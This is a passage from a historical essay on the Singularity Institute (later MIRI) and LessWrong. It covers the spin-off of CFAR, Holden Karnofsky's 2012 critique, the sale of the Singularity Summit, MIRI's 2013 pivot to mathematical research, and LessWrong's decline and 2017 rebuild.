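Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the Institute since 2005, looked back on this period in *The Singularity Wars* (February 2013). He thought the work on LessWrong and rationality had been a highly successful tactic for bringing in "smart, committed new researchers and organizers", but a distraction as a strategy for protecting humanity from AI. He was glad the Institute had handed it over to CFAR.

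Muehlhauser replied in the comments that the focus on rationality was deliberate. When the Institute wrote about advanced technology, it did not find enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". So Yudkowsky built a community around good thinking, and once it had enough people, the Institute returned its focus to AI.

Fox had stumbled on the Institute's own website in 2005 and had assumed that others would do the same. He now partly gave way, accepting that the rationality work had done a much better job of bringing in good people. Muehlhauser granted that many useful people had come through the writing on AI, including Fox himself, Institute employee Louie Helm, and Edwin Evans, but said there were too few people like them. Evans had backed half of the matching challenge, the best-known fundraising drive on LessWrong.

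The recruiting was clearly deliberate, since Yudkowsky had announced the plan on Overcoming Bias before the site opened. It is harder to judge whether writing about AI alone really drew the wrong people. In his review of MIRI's outreach in 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that it had attracted people for their interest in future technology rather than their ability to reason, and that their replies to Yudkowsky's basic arguments had read like free association. He also reported that MIRI's staff had given talks on AI at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere in 2013, and that these had produced no results yet. The only talks he knew of that had led to donations were at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and already shared many of MIRI's assumptions. This fits his theory, but he was judging after less than a year and mostly from impressions.

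He had also begun asking everyone who did something useful for MIRI how they had first heard of it. The most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by the Sequences. Both answers support his case for writing about reasoning. They are weaker evidence that LessWrong itself brought people in, because Yudkowsky had written most of the Sequences before the site existed and published the story elsewhere. Among the respondents, 18% in 2011 and 22% in 2012 had come to LessWrong through the story. A good part of what people credit to LessWrong may be due to Yudkowsky, an unusually persuasive writer who would have found readers wherever he published.

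Fox gave way only on recruitment, which he had praised from the start. His other point, that the site was a distraction, was about the Institute's time, and it holds up better than his concession suggests. In February 2011, nearly two years after the site opened, Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. The work planned for Muehlhauser that August included papers and a report on open problems in Friendly AI, but also more articles for LessWrong and more courses on rationality. The Institute was using people it had recruited to recruit more. That makes sense for a while if the main shortage is good researchers, and Muehlhauser could answer that in 2009 it was.

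Nobody knows how many of these people would have come without LessWrong. Fox found the Institute without it, and Salamon was working there by 2008. Muehlhauser was already writing about critical thinking for a large audience, and might have come across Good's paragraph elsewhere a year later. But he seems less likely to have quit his job over it without first spending months reading and arguing on LessWrong.

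## The split of 2012 and 2013 and its effect on the site

### A separate organisation for the teaching

The Institute started moving its rationality training into a separate organization while the 2011 camps were still running. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, compiled by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, dates the articles of incorporation of the Feynman Foundation, the nonprofit legal entity that became CFAR, to 18 July 2011.

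A month later, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) proposed to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that the Institute could focus on Friendly AI research. The new organisation would teach courses like those of that summer's camps. The Institute intended to keep LessWrong, which then had over 100,000 unique visitors a month, and to publish posts there to keep it active. It would use the site to recruit supporters and to get readers to work on research problems, as they already had in decision theory. The plan called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent".

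When LessWrong readers discussed the plan in *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, one asked why the Institute wasn't spinning off the Singularity Summit along with the training, since the same reasoning applied. He wrote that a slightly uncharitable explanation was that the training had opponents inside the Institute and the Summit did not. A simpler explanation is that the Summit was starting to make a profit.

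The new organisation used the name "Rationality Group" for its first months. On 29 March 2012 Anna Salamon announced three camps in the San Francisco Bay Area, in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). Two would last three days (11 to 13 May and 22 to 24 June) and one would last eight (21 to 28 July). The announcement opened with a 2011 participant's advice that "if you're looking for superpowers, this is the place to start". The organisers also offered LessWrong readers prizes for inventing exercises.

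The name Center for Applied Rationality first appeared in the Institute's *Progress Report, April 2012*, published on 8 May, and the organisation changed its legal name to match on 10 July. In August the Center held SPARC, a week-long camp for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. The Institute hoped SPARC would also help it find young mathematicians for its own research, so it still saw the teaching as a way to recruit.

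The date CFAR became a tax-exempt charity is less clear. The *Timeline* gives 26 July 2011, eight days after the date on the articles, but it gives the same day for the articles' approval. The Institute's July 2012 newsletter reports that CFAR had "recently" received the status, which is more plausible. At that point the Institute still expected the separation later in the year. By 19 December the Institute was calling CFAR "now-separate", and the *January 2013 Newsletter* adds that CFAR was running entirely on its own funding. Salamon had left the Institute to become CFAR's executive director.

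### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012, the day the first of the three camps began, Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. He posted the essay only there because he believed everyone interested would see it.

Karnofsky had three objections to the Institute's case about AI. He thought that an AI set loose to pursue a "Friendly" goal would probably turn out disastrously, even if a hundred experts had checked its design. He thought the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works out the best action and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out, the way Google Maps suggests a route. And he thought the future would probably differ so much from what the Institute imagined that its theories would be useless.

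Karnofsky then turned to the Institute, in a part that a reader reposted for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. He wrote that the staff and their supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, or understood rationality unusually well, and that he knew of no compelling evidence for either. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought they didn't show that their author was rational, just as sensible essays about basketball wouldn't show that the essayist could play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations.

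He thought this belief was doing harm. When outsiders rejected the Institute's arguments, it tended to conclude that they reasoned badly instead of improving the arguments. It also listened too much to people who already shared its assumptions, and hired them.

Karnofsky thought the way the Institute spent its time did not match its goals. The core staff seemed more focused on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky seemed busy with books for a popular audience. Karnofsky considered the defence that making people more rational would eventually bring the Institute more and better support. He replied that if this was its main activity, the Institute had even more reason to test whether its views really came from superior rationality, and that it was not doing so.

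Luke Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that most of his complaints were either correct, especially those about past management, or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing. In his full reply, Muehlhauser objected that cognitive scientists do not use "rationality" to mean worldly success. He still thought the staff and LessWrong's readers were more rational than most people, but he said the staff, himself included, had often overestimated themselves. He had helped launch CFAR partly because he thought the Institute needed to become more rational.

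He defended the community work as a necessary first stage. A Friendly AI team, he said, would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the Institute had neither until very recently. Karnofsky answered that a charity with a mission as broad as building a movement is harder to check than one with a narrow research task, so donors need more evidence that its people are exceptional. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think they were enough evidence of that.

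In the comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser admitted that when he became executive director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He had hoped other people could run it while he wrote the Sequences and did research, but they had not managed it either.

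A commenter with experience at Wikimedia said that charities commonly take years to learn such things. Another worried that if the Institute had overlooked the standard advice on running a nonprofit, which anyone could find in a beginner's book, it might also be overlooking basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That worry is fair, though poor bookkeeping is weak evidence about anyone's grasp of AI.

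The split was already under way when Karnofsky posted his essay, so the essay did not cause it. CFAR's legal entity was ten months old by then, the Institute had published its plan to hand over the training nine months earlier, and CFAR had announced its final name three days before. Karnofsky himself mentioned that the spin-off was in progress. He may have had some earlier influence, because he had raised some of the same complaints with the staff in February 2011, before the plan existed, but nothing in the plan suggests that he did.

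Karnofsky may have hastened one change. The 2011 plan was for Yudkowsky to finish his books on rationality and then return to Friendly AI. The July 2012 newsletter, written two months after Karnofsky criticised the books, reported that they were on hold, that the Institute had hired a professional author to take them over, and that Yudkowsky was planning a series on open problems in Friendly AI. The timing suggests that the criticism played a part but doesn't prove it. The Institute was now moving towards Friendly AI theory, which Karnofsky had said was probably useless.

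### The sale of the Summit and the name

Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for people interested in fast-changing technology, approached the Institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, a few months after the reader had asked why the Institute was keeping it. The deal took about a year. Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it was acquiring the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org. The Institute would find another name and help produce the Summit in some later years.

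Neither side announced a price. The Institute put most of the money into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers and could not use that portion for running costs. In the January newsletter, Muehlhauser credited Michael Vassar, who had left the presidency more than a year earlier, with building the conference into something worth buying, and compared the sale to a successful start-up exit. The Summit did not last long under Singularity University, which, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, did not continue it in its original form.

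The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of a new name in 2009, but the immediate reason for the change was the sale. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) said researchers had told it they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. It chose a bland name, like those of university departments. MIRI moved its website to intelligence.org in February.

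### From a movement to mathematics

In December 2012 Muehlhauser told supporters that the Institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement. He summed up the result as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the Institute now had enough supporters that qualified researchers were available if it could afford to hire them.

The new research had started the month before, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz spent a week in Berkeley on a problem about AIs that rewrite themselves. Such an AI would need to establish that its successor reasons soundly. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that relies on proofs would therefore have trouble verifying a successor that reasons the same way. Christiano arrived with an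 idea for using probabilities to get around related limits, and the group spent most of the week proving that one version after another failed. The version that held up became MIRI's first mathematical result. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on the draft within hours of its appearance online in March 2013.

MIRI celebrated its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute with a party in San Francisco on 11 April, according to its April 2013 newsletter. Two days later, MIRI (2013) gave its reasons in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. It would do less public outreach because it was not sure that more outreach would achieve much, and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same work with a prestige it could not match. It would put most of its research effort into mathematics because few people could do good work on AI strategy or the philosophical problems, and academics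 rarely took up such work. A mathematics workshop, by contrast, cost about $5,000 and might produce a result.

One of these reasons weakened the case for LessWrong. Yudkowsky's 2009 plan was to produce rationalists first and then recruit from them. In 2013 MIRI argued that any mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a clearly stated problem, and might work on it "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". Such a person would not have to read the Sequences first. But Yudkowsky's three colleagues at the November workshop all already had ties to the Institute. Herreshoff had worked with it on and off since 2007, Christiano was a research associate, and Barasz was one of the donors behind that winter's matching drive.

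Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky went on to run, reviewed some of MIRI's mathematics in 2016. Its advisers thought the papers amounted to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early and had helped start other projects, including CFAR.

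### Who was left with LessWrong

The teaching had gone to CFAR and the conference to Singularity University, but LessWrong stayed where it was. In April 2013 MIRI explained that it had once done research, rationality training and the Summit, and now did only research. It did not mention LessWrong, although Muehlhauser had named the site in December as one of the main ways the Institute had built its movement. No announcement has turned up saying who would be responsible for the site.

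MIRI kept the domain and was still helping to pay for the site around 2017, while Tricycle continued to host it. Tricycle's founder, Matthew Fallshaw, was among the Institute's most active volunteers in April 2012, according to that month's progress report.

The Institute was still interested in the site when it announced its change of direction. Its December 2012 newsletter promoted a list of more than 50 pieces of original research by LessWrong users and reported that the Institute had updated over 120 pages of the site's wiki. Yudkowsky had also just written a new sequence there, but his attention was moving elsewhere. He had intended to publish his open-problems series on LessWrong. In October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told Karnofsky that he needed to describe the problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first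 draft". When Muehlhauser listed his own and two colleagues' work in the same conversation, he included "community building stuff" but did not mention LessWrong.

A few years later, the people looking after the site were unsure who controlled parts of it. The LessWrong Wiki page from about 2017 lists a user called Vaniver as "benevolent dictator", another user, Elo, as community administrator, and Yudkowsky as "departed spiritual leader". A table of the site's assets has question marks for the email, the wiki and the code on GitHub. It gives Elo as the owner of lesswrong.com, which contradicts the later statement that MIRI owns it, but this may only mean that Elo looked after it.

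### Why activity fell

LessWrong did not collapse when the Institute changed course. Deku-shrub and colleagues place its peak between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at the highest point, and its low in 2016 and 2017. Responses to the user survey were still rising in late 2012. The only account of the low point is a 2016 description of a much less active community with fewer submissions and a little-used wiki, so the size of the fall is unknown.

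MIRI was turning away from LessWrong's audience, which was much larger than its own. MIRI's old site, singularity.org, had averaged 14,843 visitors a month, and MIRI was pleased that intelligence.org roughly doubled that in 2013. In 2011, LessWrong had reported more than three times as many monthly visitors as intelligence.org had in 2013.

The decline can't be due only to Yudkowsky no longer writing for the site, because he had finished the Sequences in April 2009 and the site grew for at least two years afterwards. Newcomers had a large stock of his essays to read, and his Harry Potter story kept bringing in new readers. He published the story's last chapter in March 2015, shortly before the site's worst years. Losing those new readers probably hurt the site, though there are no figures on where readers came from in that period.

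Deku-shrub and colleagues write that many core members also stopped posting around 2013, and that prominent authors moved to their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject was within LessWrong's bounds. Scott Alexander, for example, who had run the user surveys, marked the site's fifth anniversary in March 2014 on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. LessWrong depended on a few good writers and could not easily replace them, and their departure gave the remaining authors less reason to post there.

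The growth of the Bay Area community, which the Institute had helped to bring about, also drew people away from the site. In the January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser credited the Visiting Fellows programme with essentially creating that community. People who lived near each other could discuss over dinner what they would once have posted. CFAR also developed its techniques mostly offline, and according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* it held seven of its main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014. With perhaps 30 people at each, that is a few hundred participants a year, far too few to account for a large fall in readership. But they were probably among the site's keenest users, so their absence could have mattered disproportionately.

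Raymond Arnold, who has organised LessWrong groups since 2011 and now works on the site, emphasises that nobody was in charge. He writes on the site's team page that LessWrong "almost died" and that several half-hearted attempts to revive it failed. By his account, someone eventually noticed that nobody had the mandate to make sweeping changes. Somebody proposed Vaniver (Matthew Graves), and others agreed.

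The split does more to explain why the decline lasted than why it began. LessWrong had not had a clearly named manager in its good years either, but while Yudkowsky was writing there and the Institute wanted recruits, somebody with authority had a reason to care whether the site worked. After 2013, MIRI needed the site less and CFAR had its own workshops to run. Writers leaving and the pull of Berkeley seem to have started the decline, and nobody was then responsible for bringing the writers back or giving them a better place to publish.

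### The rebuild

Vaniver announced the open beta of a rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0, on 20 September 2017, according to the reference list on EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The team that built it, later named Lightcone Infrastructure, still develops it. According to LessWrong's team page in 2026, Oliver Habryka leads the project, and Yudkowsky occasionally advises but no longer helps to run the site. MIRI owns the domain. The team is legally part of CFAR but makes its own decisions about the site, according to an undated part of the page that may describe an earlier arrangement.
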